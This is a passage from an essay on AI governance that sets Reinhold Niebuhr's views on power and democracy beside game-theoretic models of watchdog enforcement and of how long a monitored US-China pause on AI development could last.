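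Governments, the obvious alternative, are groups too, and Niebuhr thought nations the most selfish of all. He criticized thinkers who considered people too selfish to govern themselves and therefore wanted an absolute ruler. They had forgotten, he argued, that the ruler is also a person and that power worsens the inclination to injustice. A government that controlled the pace of AI might exempt its own military projects, favor companies that supported it at elections, or decide that its country's lead was too valuable to risk by slowing down.

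A game theorist would answer that officials have payoffs like everyone else, so a model can include them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official gains 2 by ignoring a lab's violation, perhaps through the promise of a well-paid job, and loses 10 if someone exposes this. The official will enforce the rule if the chance of exposure is more than 20 per cent. One watchdog with a 10 per cent chance of exposing the official is not enough, but three such watchdogs working independently would have a combined chance of 27 per cent.

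Balanced power answers the objection that every enforcer needs another enforcer above it. Courts, newspapers, opposition parties and rival labs can all serve as watchdogs, since each has its own reasons to expose a corrupt official, and nobody has to be at the top. This arrangement is close to what Niebuhr meant by competing assertions of interest. He thought people were just enough to make democracy possible, but he also wrote that "man's inclination to injustice makes democracy necessary", and he valued democratic institutions because they place checks on rulers.

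The calculation assumes that the watchdogs are independent, but Niebuhr gives a reason to doubt this. If an official ignores a violation to keep the country ahead of a foreign enemy, the courts, the newspapers and the opposition may all sympathize, and if they all ignore it too, they provide no protection. A game theorist could include this shared loyalty in the payoffs, but would first have to recognize it. Watchdogs in other countries would help because they do not share the loyalty, although they would have their own biases.

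### Rules between countries

No authority stands above the United States and China, so an agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing. A rule that binds only one country could backfire. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that some domestic limits reduce the danger from the leading country's AI but increase the total danger. These limits slow the leader at a late stage, when a follower that is still racing can catch up and also have very powerful AI.

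The same paper examines how long two countries could sustain a mutual pause by monitoring each other and threatening to resume. The follower starts six months behind. It would need a year to catch a leader that has stopped, because at first it progresses mostly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. That gives the leader time to detect cheating and respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to catch up. Each country then has to monitor the other more closely, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

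In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, but even with monitoring costs halved, the pause in the example could last only about half that long. The values the two countries place on winning and on safety are assumptions. Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so the countries might never start the pause even when they could sustain it.

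Niebuhr also expected any balance between rivals to fail in the end, but he blamed ambition. In Gan's model, a pause could eventually fail even if every country were content with its position, because better hardware makes cheating quicker. If Gan is right, negotiators should limit the growth of computing power or make monitoring cheaper. But a pause could fail well before the technical limit if Niebuhr is right and one side decides that it deserves better terms.

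Enforcing an agreement may be harder than verifying compliance. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 review of ways to monitor AI chips and data centers, leaves open what should happen after one country catches another cheating, and how each could check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Gan assumes a country that discovers cheating will restart its own development, because recovering its position is worth the extra risk. The threat is credible, but carrying it out would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

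Niebuhr hoped great powers would do more than threaten each other. He thought a stable agreement between them would have to involve smaller countries, because those countries' affairs would otherwise keep drawing the powers into conflict, and that the agreement would give the smaller countries some constitutional protection. But he doubted that institutions could create trust where no community existed. Nations had mostly formed through shared history, often including a common enemy, and he thought fear of anarchy united people less than fear of a particular enemy. By that reasoning, a visible AI disaster might unite rival governments more than any warning about one, but they would become less united as the memory faded.
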